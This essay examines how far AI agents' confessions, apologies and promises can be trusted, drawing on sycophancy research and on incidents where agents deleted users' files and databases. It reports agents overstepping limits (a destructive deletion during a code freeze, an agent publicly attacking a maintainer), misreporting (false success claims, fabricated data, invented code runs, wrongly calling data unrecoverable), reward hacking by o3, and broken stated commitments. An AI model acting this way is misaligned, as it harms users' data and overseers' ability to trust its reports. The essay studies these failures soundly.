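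One objection is that nobody sends a message about a giraffe executive in earnest. Advait Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, argues that absurd answers to absurd questions are in a sense correct, since the person asking wants something funny to share. On that reading, ChatGPT was responding to a joke with a joke, so its reply is weak evidence of how it responds to a serious complaint.

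Shane had anticipated this. She also told ChatGPT that it had advised her to plant her radishes too late in the season, a plausible mistake that it had not made. It apologised again, said it had given generic timing better suited to tomatoes or beans, and promised to tailor its advice to radishes in future.

Other chatbots have apologised with little basis. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) describes an exchange in which Microsoft Copilot apologised and then asked the user what the topic had been. In another, a user asked Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man. Gemini began its answer with "You're absolutely right", although the user had only asked a question.

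These are single conversations, mostly with older models that had no record to check. They prove that models sometimes make false admissions, including sincere-sounding ones with technical detail, but they can't show how common such admissions are.

### How often models give in to a challenge

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues described it as a general property of assistants trained on human ratings, and traced it partly to raters favouring agreeable answers over accurate ones. Laban and colleagues found that models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?". Both results come from older models. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) summarise both findings and add newer measurements in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*.

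Alnasser's team had 14 models answer questions and then challenged the answers, producing 32,340 replies. The models explicitly apologised in 33% of those replies, but kept their original claim in 59% of the apologies. An apology on its own is weak evidence that a model has conceded anything. The share of replies in which a model dropped its claim altogether ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model.

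A concession isn't always an error. A model that changes a wrong answer after a challenge has done what the user wanted. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) set out to separate the reasons models change their answers. They replayed conversations in which a model had answered a question, then added one line from the user and asked again. For comparison, they ran the same replay without the added line, since models sometimes change their answers without any pressure.

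In about 760,000 replays with eleven leading models, the wording of the user's challenge strongly affected how often the models changed their answers. Most of the questions asked whether an action in a short story was morally wrong. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the comparison. When the user mildly disputed the answer without taking a side, the difference was only 5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with differences of 13 points for the stated opinion and 22 for the mild dispute, so a model that keeps its answer under one kind of accusation may change it under another.

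The models also changed their answers far more often on questions they had already answered inconsistently. Under the stated opinion, the effect was about 40 points larger on those questions than on ones the model always answered the same way. If this carries over to agents, an accusation should most affect an agent with little or no record of what it did, such as one whose history has just been compacted.

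Huang and Zhang found that on arithmetic questions, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. In both cases, the user sees the model change its answer.

Longer pressure wears down even strong models. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns. On questions containing a false assumption, GPT-5.6 Terra ended up asserting the falsehood in 25% of conversations within five turns and in 65% within 25. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 51% and 97%. (These include a few conversations in which the model didn't state the correct answer even at the start.)

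When the researchers could read a model's reasoning, they found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the analysed turns in which the model gave in. One DeepSeek model agreed that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road, although its reasoning had identified agreeing as a lie. A model's concession can therefore differ from the conclusion it has just reached. Yue's agent was under far less pressure than the models in the study, because she reproached it only once.

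Agents that can consult files don't always do better. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested coding agents with a user who insisted on something the project's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with the user in all six of their replies, while Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never did in six replies each. The sample is small, but the gap is as large as it could be.

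The experiments mostly measure whether a model gives up a claim about the world, so none of these percentages is a rate of false admissions. An accused agent has to say what it did, often without having made any earlier claim about it. Still, the results make it very likely that the rate of false admissions varies between models and with the wording of the question.

### Is it worth asking at all?

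Some writers conclude that users shouldn't ask a model to explain itself. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, writes in One Useful Thing's *How to Get an AI to Lie to You* that asking an AI how it reached an answer will "guarantee a lie", because the model makes up an explanation that looks right. Shane's demonstrations and most of the research on the reasons models give support him. If the explanation is only a likely piece of text, a user who relies on it may be worse off than one who never asked, because it can stop them from looking for the real cause.

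The best reply is that a question can prompt an agent to check its work. In Yang and colleagues' main example, a coding agent had reported that its change would ensure that certain database tables existed, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent re-examined its code and found that the code was discarding every database command because each one began with a comment. The user's complaint had not mentioned this cause. In the case of the miscounted to-do list, too, the user asked how six items had become 14, and the agent listed the directory and counted again.

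This kind of follow-up was common in their collection. The median case had 19 tool calls after the first disputed report, though these included repairs as well as checks. An agent with a log and a command line often has something to look up, whereas ChatGPT had nothing when Shane asked about her radishes.

The reply is convincing about what an agent did, but it doesn't give the agent any special authority, because another reader could read the same records just as well. Yang and colleagues built a checker from GPT-6 Astra that received a report and the record of the work behind it. The checker had taken no part in the work and was not shown any of the later challenges or admissions. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Mollick's advice mostly stands for questions about why an agent acted, since files seldom record why a model chose one command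 over another.

The agent's answer to Yue would be much better evidence if it had quoted commands from its log.

### An admission in numbers

The value of an admission depends on how often guilty agents admit and how often innocent ones do. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent did what it admits to is

P(guilty | admission) = P(guilty) × P(admission | guilty) ÷ P(admission)

where P(admission) covers guilty and innocent agents together.

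Suppose that 100 agents have broken a rule and 100 have not, so the probability of guilt is 50% before anyone asks. Suppose also, for illustration, that an accusing question ("Why did you delete my files?") gets an admission from 95 of the guilty agents and 60 of the innocent ones. Of the 155 admissions, 95 are true, so an admission raises the probability of guilt only to 61%. A denial is more informative. It comes from only five guilty agents and 40 innocent ones, so it lowers the probability to 11%.

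A neutral question ("What did you do with my files?") might get admissions from 70 guilty agents and five innocent ones. It misses more guilty agents, but each admission is much better evidence.

| Question | Guilty who admit | Innocent who admit | Guilt after an admission | Guilt after no admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accusing | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Neutral | 70% | 5% | 93% | 24% |

The 70% may be too high. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule while working. In 172 such runs across ten models, the agent disclosed the violation in 62 (36%), usually with a justification, and falsely reported that it had complied in 60. If a neutral question got admissions from guilty agents at the same 36% rate, and from 5% of innocent agents, an admission would raise the probability of guilt to 88%. Without an admission, the probability would still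 be 40%.

The rate at which innocent agents falsely confess can be very low or quite high. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute asked ordinary models whether they had hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations. Nobody had trained these behaviours into them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, depending on the behaviour, while two Qwen models did so in 2.5% or fewer. If 70% of guilty models confessed, a confession would raise the probability that a model was guilty from 50% to about 78% with a false-confession rate of 20%, and to about 97% with a rate of 2.5%.

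Cooney and colleagues also put yes-or-no questions to the ordinary Llama model and to a version trained to have a hidden objective. For 11 of the questions, the correct answer was "yes" for the trained version and "no" for the ordinary one. The trained version said yes to three and the ordinary one to four, so an admission can evidently be worthless as evidence of a fault. Eleven questions put to one pair of models are far too few to establish a general rate, and they concerned the model's objectives, which it can't look up in a log.

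Yue had watched the commands run, so she started well above 50%. If she was 99% sure that the agent had been removing her mail, its admission would have raised that to 99.4%, using the illustrative rates for an accusing question. A denial would have lowered it only to about 93%, and she would have been right to disbelieve it.

She didn't know why it had happened, and in particular whether the agent still had her rule when it began. The same arithmetic applies to its answer, "Yes, I remember". Suppose an agent that had kept the rule throughout would say this 95% of the time, and one that had lost it would say so 90% of the time, because it had just read the rule in her message. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the answer raises the probability that the agent had kept the rule from 50% to about 51%.

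## How have other agents' accounts compared with the records?

Nobody has published the log needed to check the agent's reply to Yue. In other incidents, the people affected posted the agent's commands, counted the missing files or tried to get their data back, and in one case the company behind the agent confirmed what had happened. The agents were mostly right about what they had done, but much less reliable about whether the damage was permanent and why it had happened.

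### What the agents did

In September 2026 a developer named Craig was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock-option data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that he had told the agent to work on copies and leave his working files alone. The first ten of eleven repair tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing fixes.

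*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and deleted the files there. It logged 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. By the developer's count, 7,332 of those files belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 were live.

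The agent then told Craig to stop and read its message, and wrote "I broke something". The script had already finished, so the warning came too late. But Craig had not accused the agent, which makes its admission much better evidence than one that follows an accusation. A smaller example comes from a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. Claude tried to remove an unused function but deleted the whole file. It then wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and restored the file before the user said anything.

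Craig's agent was right about what it had done, but its first words did not indicate the scale of the damage. The scale was hard to judge because the script had also damaged the folder where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history. According to InternetUA, Git's index survived but the stored contents did not, so Git could still list thousands of files that it could no longer restore. Anyone who checked the damage by listing file names would have badly underestimated it. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable, and Craig had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

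These figures all come from Craig's post on Reddit, which is no longer there. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

Google's coding tool Antigravity also correctly described what it had done. In late 2025 it erased the D: drive of a user named Tassos. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, the command was "rmdir /s /q d:\", which removes everything on the drive without asking for confirmation. When Tassos asked whether he had given permission, the agent replied, "No, you absolutely did not give me permission to do that." It said it was horrified and "deeply, deeply sorry".

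The command supports the agent's account of what it did, but its answer about permission was incomplete. Tassos's question invited a simple "no", which the agent gave. He had not asked it to erase the drive, but by using Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking first, he had agreed in advance to commands he would not see.

### Whether the damage was permanent

The clearest false statement in any of these confessions was about recovering deleted data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of the software business SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code in the browser. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent ran database commands and deleted a live company database with thousands of entries. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as later saying that it had "made a catastrophic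 error in judgment", "panicked", and "destroyed all production data" (the data that a live service uses, not test data).

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this unacceptable. His confirmation is stronger evidence than the agent's confession, because Replit had its own records and no reason to exaggerate.

The agent had also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data through a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, because it said it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident*.

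Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to what appears to be Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback reverses "any database changes" along with code edits. The passage refers to the development environment, so an agent that had read it might reasonably have been unsure whether a rollback would restore a production database. But the agent had no good basis for calling recovery impossible. The engineer Jack Vanlightly points out that Lemkin recovered his data by going against the agent's advice. If Lemkin had trusted the whole confession because its first half was true, he could have lost a database he was able to restore.

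Published accounts also repeated the agent's mistake. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists the case as one of "permanent data loss". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says Lemkin could not roll back the changes, but a few lines later reports Masad's statement that the company had backups.

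Agents' accounts of the damage are not always too pessimistic. After erasing Tassos's drive, Antigravity suggested recovery software and possibly a professional. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that even Recuva, a popular recovery program, could not restore his media files. The loss seems to have been real, but the advice was still sound because it gave him something to try.

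Another Antigravity user reported in July 2026 that the agent had wiped a C: drive. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes a message in which the agent recommended several recovery programs and then called the damage "irreparable". The agent also took full responsibility for "this unprecedented disaster", although Tassos's case the year before was similar. An agent cannot see other users' sessions, so it could not know whether its mistake was the first of its kind.

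An agent has difficulty judging whether deleted data can be recovered for a similar reason. Its context may contain the deletion command and the computer's response, but backups and old versions are often on systems it has not looked at. To find out, it would have to read the documentation, query the hosting service or attempt a restore.

### Why it happened

The cause of a failure can be hard to establish even when the commands are visible, as happened with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Days after Lemkin's loss, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the security company Cyware, asked the agent to rename a folder and move its files into a new one. The agent issued a command to create the new folder, then commands to move the files, and the files disappeared.

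"I have failed you completely and catastrophically," the agent wrote. It had reviewed its commands and concluded that the one creating the folder "likely failed silently" and that it had then sent the files "to an unknown location". It called the result irreversible.

Gupta published a different explanation. He wrote that when someone moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows renames the file instead, so each file had taken the same name and overwritten the one before. An account in the AI Incident Database presents this explanation as fact. But Gupta had also written that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had prepared the analysis with the help of AI.

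Readers on Hacker News found problems with it. One wrote that Windows gives an error if you try to move several files at once onto a single file name. Another pointed out that overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but the output showed no such file. A third said the command would have created the missing folder by itself, which conflicts with the first objection. The thread did not settle the matter.

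The agent and Gupta both trace the loss to the failure to create a folder, but their explanations differ on whether the files could be recovered. If the files had overwritten one another, searching elsewhere would find nothing, but if they were in an unknown location, it was too early to call the loss irreversible. The agent could not tell which was true because its security settings prevented it from searching outside the project folder. It was suitably cautious in calling the cause "likely", but it stated the outcome as a certainty.

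The Replit agent's claim that it panicked is even harder to check, because it describes an internal state that no database record could confirm. One of the changes Masad announced, an automatic separation of development and production databases, suggests a more ordinary contributing cause. The agent had presumably been able to reach live data while doing development work.

In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, on the same Google forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent that had meant to delete one conflicting folder but deleted an entire web application. The agent wrote first that it had "accidentally" run the command and then, in the same message, that the command "went rogue". The command removes whatever folder it is pointed at, so a wrong or badly formed path is a far likelier explanation, and one compatible with the agent's first statement.

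In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the agent's written account, in which it admitted guessing that the deletion would affect only a test environment and failing to verify this. The session record could show that the agent ran no check, but research on introspection leaves open questions such as whether anything like a guess took place inside the model. The hosting company, Railway, later restored the data.

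Models do better when they explain a failure from a log. In December 2025 Willison (2025) quoted Claude's answer to someone whose Mac had lost most of its files after a Claude Code session. Claude had read the log and identified the command "rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/". The final "~/" means the user's entire home directory. Anyone who knows the notation can see that this command would have done the damage, no matter who points it out. But Claude's word "accidentally" explains very little about why the model had added those two characters.

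### Promises and repeat incidents

None of the confessions quoted so far contains a promise like the one Yue received. After Lemkin's loss, the promises came from Masad, who announced the separation of databases, a better rollback system and a planning-only mode.

The case closest to Yue's in this respect also involved an OpenClaw agent. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code the agent had submitted. The agent published a blog post attacking him and accusing him of prejudice against AI contributors. It later posted an apology, promising to read projects' policies before contributing and to limit its comments to the work. Shambaugh observed that it was still submitting code to other projects.

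Both the attack and the apology were public, so nobody had to rely on the agent's word for either. It is less clear whether the agent broke its promise, because submitting more code is not a second personal attack and an agent could do it while following each project's rules. After apologizing, the agent did not stop and wait for someone to review what had gone wrong.

In the other cases, most of the available evidence of recurrence comes from different users of the same product. flyingpenguin's *AI Coding Tools Are Destroying Data and Drives Without Warning* reports that several Antigravity users had lost parts of their projects, and the report of a wiped C: drive came months later. Claude has a similar history, which includes the Mac in December 2025 and Craig's files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another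 deletion, which the model explained as "Sorry, typo". The same site's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes one more.

In these reports, an apology to one user did not prevent the same kind of failure for another. The reports can't show how often such accidents happen, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without one.

### Reports of success

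When nobody has complained, agents tend to make the opposite mistake in describing their work, claiming success they did not achieve. In a laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty AI researchers tried to make OpenClaw agents fail. Four agents ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. They had their own email accounts and unrestricted command-line access on isolated machines. In several of the eleven main case studies, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system contradicted the report.

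One agent was under pressure to protect confidential information in an email but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its whole email client instead, without properly verifying that the information was gone. This made the agent less useful and still failed to do what the user wanted. The researchers describe agents reporting that they had deleted a secret while the underlying data remained accessible.

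The study searched for weaknesses and did not measure how often they occur. One clear example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The study's evidence is stronger than a screenshot of an apology because the researchers could inspect the machines and published the full log of the agents' conversations on the chat service Discord.

The agent also told Yue that it had written a hard rule into its memory. That was a report of a completed task, and OpenClaw agents have falsely reported completing tasks.

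In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run programs, although it had no tool for running code. In some conversations it said it had run them on its own laptop, and when users questioned the results it often defended the claim with more invented detail. That model is now old, and it had no record of real commands to consult, but the finding still matters as history because it shows that a detailed description of an action does not prove that the action took place.

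More than a third of the agent reports sampled by Yang and colleagues contained a false or unsupported claim. That sample is still the best measurement of how accurately working agents report what they did. The admissions above could be accurate even so, because an admission like "I deleted the drive" contains only one claim, about a visible event. A report on a long task contains many, including how many items the agent handled and whether the result works, and one error is enough to count against it.

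The contrast between the two situations suggests that which way an agent errs depends partly on what the conversation leads it to expect. An agent overstates its success when it has just finished a job and may overstate the damage when it faces an angry user. Lemkin's agent seems to have done both. According to the OECD entry, it fabricated data to cover up its error, and it later told him that nothing could be saved. A few cases can't establish a pattern, though, and the loss of Tassos's files appears to have been as bad as his agent said.

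### How these cases became known

The agent's confession is often what made the story news. Landymore's headline was *Google’s AI Deletes User’s Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology*, and the headline of Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quoted Gemini's "I Have Failed You Completely and Catastrophically". The bluntness of Claude's message to Craig amused Reddit users. The headline of *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) also mentions an apology from the agent, but Antipov and InternetUA quote only a warning and an admission from it.

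The cases can't show that agents usually admit what they did, because an agent that denied everything, or that gave a dull and accurate report of a deleted folder, would have been less likely to attract attention. *Unfinished-Bench* did not select its runs for their confessions, and most of its agents that had broken a rule did not disclose it.

The same selection may make agents look more accurate about their actions than they are. A deletion makes the news when somebody has lost files, so in nearly every published case an agent that admits to deleting files is telling the truth. Janelle Shane's experiments with ChatGPT show that false confessions are easy to produce, but a confession to deleting a folder that is still there would hardly ever be reported or appear in a collection like this one.

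Some of the original evidence has also disappeared. ITPro says that Gupta deleted his post, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* says that the Reddit post about Craig's files was deleted too. Later readers have to depend on copies and news reports.

In the table, "None quoted" means that the published extracts from the agent's account contain no promise.

| Case | What the agent did | What it said | What others established | Promise | Recurrence |
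|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted Lemkin's live database during a code freeze | Admitted it, said it had panicked, called rollback impossible | The company confirmed the deletion; the rollback worked | None quoted; the company added safeguards | Not known |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Lost Gupta's files while moving them | Blamed a folder that probably was not created; called the loss irreversible | The files were missing; the cause is disputed | None quoted | Not known |
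| Antigravity, late 2025 | Erased Tassos's D: drive | Admitted acting without permission; suggested recovery software | The command matches; the software did not recover his media | None quoted | Other users reported similar losses, one in July 2026 |
| OpenClaw and matplotlib, February 2026 | Published an attack on Shambaugh | Apologised | The posts were public | To read project policies and keep comments to the work | Kept submitting code to other projects; no second attack on him known |
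| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted the company's live database | Admitted guessing and not checking | The hosting company restored the data | Not known | Not known |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Deleted files in Craig's live project | Volunteered that it had broken something | The script logged 55,550 deletions, 48,218 of them live files by his count | None quoted | Other Claude users reported lost home directories |

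## What is the promise that it won't happen again worth?

The agent ended its reply to Yue by saying that it was sorry and that it wouldn't happen again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which may be a prediction, a command or even a threat. Likewise, "It won't happen again" may be a promise, which places the speaker under an obligation. It may be a prediction, as when an electrician says it about a blown fuse. And because the agent also told Yue that it had written a hard rule into memory, it may be a report that a setting has changed and the same request would now lead to a different result.

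A person who apologises sincerely usually means the words as a promise, a prediction and a report about memory all at once, and the listener doesn't need to separate them. For an agent, each reading needs its own evidence. The promise is worth something only if it binds somebody, and the prediction is only as reliable as the agent's ability to foresee its own behaviour. The report about memory depends on a text file and on what the model does when that file is in its context.

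### What promising requires

The best-known analysis of promising comes from the philosopher John Searle, who set it out in the 1960s. According to Sacramento State's *What is a Speech Act by John Searle*, a speaker makes a promise if and only if they use an expression that serves for promising and the "felicity conditions" hold. These are the circumstances that must obtain for the words to do their job. Searle's main ones are roughly these:

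- The speaker says that they will do, or refrain from doing, something in the future.
- The listener wants this, and the speaker believes so.
- It isn't obvious that the speaker would have done it anyway.
- The speaker intends to do it.
- The speaker intends the words to put them under an obligation to do it.

Yue's agent largely meets the early conditions. She plainly wanted it to leave her mail alone, and after that evening nobody could take this for granted. "It won't happen again" doesn't mention the speaker, but right after "I'm sorry" it is easy to hear as "I won't do it again". The two conditions about intention are more difficult. Searle allowed for insincere promises, in which the speaker takes responsibility for an intention they don't have, so even if a model has no intentions, that alone would not rule out a promise. The harder requirement is that the speaker be able to take responsibility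 at all.

Philosophers also disagree about why promises bind, and whether a model could make a binding promise depends on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sorts the theories into four main types. One type, normative power views, holds that people can create obligations simply by declaring them. Joseph Raz justifies this power by its value to those who have it, since it lets them shape their lives and cooperate with others. On his account, a model would need an interest in doing those things to have the power.

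Conventionalists hold that promises exist only because the practice of promising has rules, just as home runs exist only because baseball has rules. This looks like the easiest theory for a model to satisfy, because it can say the right words at the right moment, though the standard version, by John Rawls, also requires a promise to be voluntary and deliberate. Rawls held that the duty to keep a promise falls on people who have willingly accepted the benefits of the practice, but it is hard to say what benefit a model has accepted.

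T. M. Scanlon bases the obligation to keep a promise on the expectation that the speaker creates. His Principle F applies when A intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something, knows that B wants to be assured of it, and acts in order to give that assurance, with both of them aware of all this. A must then do it unless B releases A or there is some special justification for not doing it. Most of these conditions concern what A knows and aims at. Scanlon also discusses a "profligate pal", a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody expects him to keep the next one. A user who understands how a model produces apologies may likewise not expect the agent to keep its promise. If so, a theory based on expectation has trouble explaining what the agent owes her.

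Margaret Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment, which two parties create by openly expressing their readiness to be committed together. Nick Leonard objects that theories like this can't account for promises to small children, because they require even the person receiving the promise to have sophisticated mental states. Such theories almost certainly require at least as much of whoever makes the promise.

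Computer scientists have a way round the question of mental states. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use a definition from research on systems of several agents, in which a commitment is a record with six parts:

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Here the debtor x owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds, within the time δ, unless ρ releases x. In Yue's case, the agent would owe her a plan and a pause for approval whenever it was about to change her mail, for as long as she wanted this. Nothing in the record refers to intention, so an agent can make a commitment just by stating one.

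This definition is good enough for auditing because it specifies what would count as a breach, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to comply. Shapira and colleagues are more cautious in their study of OpenClaw agents. They don't claim that the agents are moral agents, and they use "responsibility" only for people and institutions. That usage seems safer for Yue's case too, because every theory that explains why a promise deserves trust requires more than a model is known to have.

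By one of Searle's requirements, a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what it promises, and this is easy to test on a machine. Tang and colleagues call such a promise from an agent an "empty commitment". For example, "I'll remember next time" is empty if the agent has no memory between sessions. Tang and colleagues gave 293 requests for later action to four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The models had no tools and no information about when they would run. In 37.2% of the responses, the model promised something it had no means of doing, and in another 8.7% it claimed to have done it already. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of its responses, though it also served as the judge.

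Yue's agent had memory files that could carry a rule into later sessions if the agent used them, so its promise wasn't empty in that sense.

### Who would be bound?

Even if the agent did take on an obligation, it is unclear who or what has to keep it next month. One candidate is the model itself, the file of learned numbers. But other people may use the same model at the same time, and their sessions don't have to show Yue a plan before touching their mail. Another candidate is the conversation that contains the promise. But OpenClaw starts a new session every morning by default, so a promise that bound only the conversation could lapse within hours.

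Yue's installation of OpenClaw, with its files, settings and accounts, is the most natural candidate for the party that made the promise. It lasts, and it is what she would mean by "my agent". But she can quickly switch it to another company's model, and the promise would then bind a model that had no part in making it. Only the text saved on disk could carry the promise over to the new model.

A principle in research on commitments between software agents is that one agent can't directly commit another. Tang and colleagues therefore count "A colleague will call you back" as empty when the agent has no way of passing on the request. If a later session is a separate agent, "it won't happen again" is empty too, unless something passes it on to that session. If the later session is the same agent, that is mostly because the two sessions share files.

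People keep promises partly because they may lose friends, reputation or money if they break them. Thomas Hobbes went further, arguing in the seventeenth century that words alone are "too weak to bridle mens ambition, avarice, anger" unless people fear some power that can punish them. Yue could kill the processes again, delete the program or change the model, but none of this would deter the agent. Using a model doesn't ordinarily change the numbers it learned in training, and the next session would have no record of a punishment unless somebody wrote it down. Taking away the agent's access to her mail would prevent another deletion by making it impossible, not by deterring the agent.

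### Can a model foresee its own behaviour?

A prediction can be useful even if the speaker can't be held to it. Weather forecasts, for example, are useful because forecasters have a track record. OpenClaw's statement that it won't happen again could be useful to Yue in the same way, if models were good at predicting what they will do.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether twelve models from six laboratories could predict their own behaviour, counting versions with and without reasoning separately. They used nine sets of behavioural measurements, including lying under pressure, reward hacking and breaking policies while using tools. For each situation, they measured how often the model behaved in a certain way and asked it to predict that rate. They calculated the correlation between predictions and behaviour, where 1 means that the model ranks the situations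 perfectly and 0 means that its predictions are no guide to its behaviour.

When the models saw only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predictions about themselves and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed them the exact test questions. But it was higher when the researchers asked the same models about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28) or used other models' predictions about themselves (0.35). A model's answers matched its own behaviour barely better than they matched other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general picture of how AI assistants behave, which the models could have learned from text about AI.

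The errors also leaned in one direction. The researchers measured this as

bias = average of (predicted rate − measured rate)

and for predictions from a description it was −0.19, so on average the models put their rates 19 percentage points too low. On a test of misuse under pressure the figure was −0.42. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B had to say how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, and it predicted 0% for every subject. Across the tests where a high rate was harmful, asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general lowered the answers by 15 points. Frontier models did not do detectably better than smaller ones, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest gain.

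These predictions covered a range of situations, and none of the models had just made the mistake in question. An agent that can see its own failure might do better. Blandfort and Pawar provide some evidence on this. In one condition, they showed the models their own measured behaviour in other situations. That raised the correlation to 0.19, but a separate model given the same history reached 0.28. So a record of past behaviour helps, but the agent that produced it isn't the best at predicting from it. Yue might have learned more by asking how often a capable AI agent would break such a rule in a large inbox. The answer would have been at least as accurate, with less flattery.

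The agent's understanding of what it did wrong is also a poor basis for predicting whether it will do it again. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of them on programming and research tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program whose answer the scorer would compare with a correct one. Its program looked up the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, returned it, and disabled a step needed to time the work properly.

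METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan to cheat followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR also notes that such models claim they would never cheat like this. On another task, METR added instructions not to cheat and ran each version 20 times. Most runs still contained a plan to cheat. In a version that presented the task as helping scientists, with real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

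A test that rewards high scores differs from the task of managing an inbox, and METR acknowledges that the models may have treated some tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome. On other tasks, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted. o3 is also an old model by now. But the tests show that a model can describe an act as wrong and still do it, so the admission by Yue's agent that "it directly broke the rule you'd set" is weak evidence about what it would do next.

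### Do models keep the commitments they state?

Experiments on promise-keeping give high rates of failure, but they differ a good deal in how closely they resemble a promise to a user.

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had nine models play six classic games, such as one in which each player decides how many fish to take from a shared lake. Every player's intended move was announced publicly, and the model then chose its real move in private. The models departed from their announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models usually showed no awareness in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

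A serious objection to reading this as a rate of broken promises is that the researchers assigned the announcements, so that every model would face the same choices. A person may not feel bound by a promise someone else made in their name either. The rules also made announcements free and non-binding, and many departures from them earned the model more points. Shi and colleagues expect that models would also break promises they made themselves, but their experiment doesn't test this.

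*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) came closer to Yue's situation by having models agree to a way of working. In the main test, the model was told to read 50 files one at a time, although it had a tool for reading them in a batch. Under the default wording, none of six models followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure and then used the batch tool in all ten of its sessions.

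The same study has some of the best evidence for the agent's promise. When the request explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models had compliance rates between 90% and 100%, though GPT-4o stayed at zero and Llama 3.3 70B at 10%. After a failure under the default wording, a single correcting message fixed the problem in all 30 sessions. A reproach like Yue's may well improve an agent's behaviour for the rest of the conversation.

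That result comes from one author, older models and one kind of task, and it doesn't extend to later sessions. Compliance also depended on the instruction. The models complied 97% of the time when asked to record a reason for each decision, but only 4% of the time when asked to find and mask personal data before analysing a document, although no tool offered a shortcut. Yue's agent said it had adopted a rule to show a plan and get approval before executing it. That rule resembles the masking task because both require a first step that the work could go ahead without.

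Agents can also fail to carry out a promise that nobody has cancelled. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) measured how often this happened in tests of agents in group chats. When the models had no policy to guide them, the rate was 64% for a Llama model, 36% for GPT-6 Luna, 31% for Qwen3.8-27B, and 8% for both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma.

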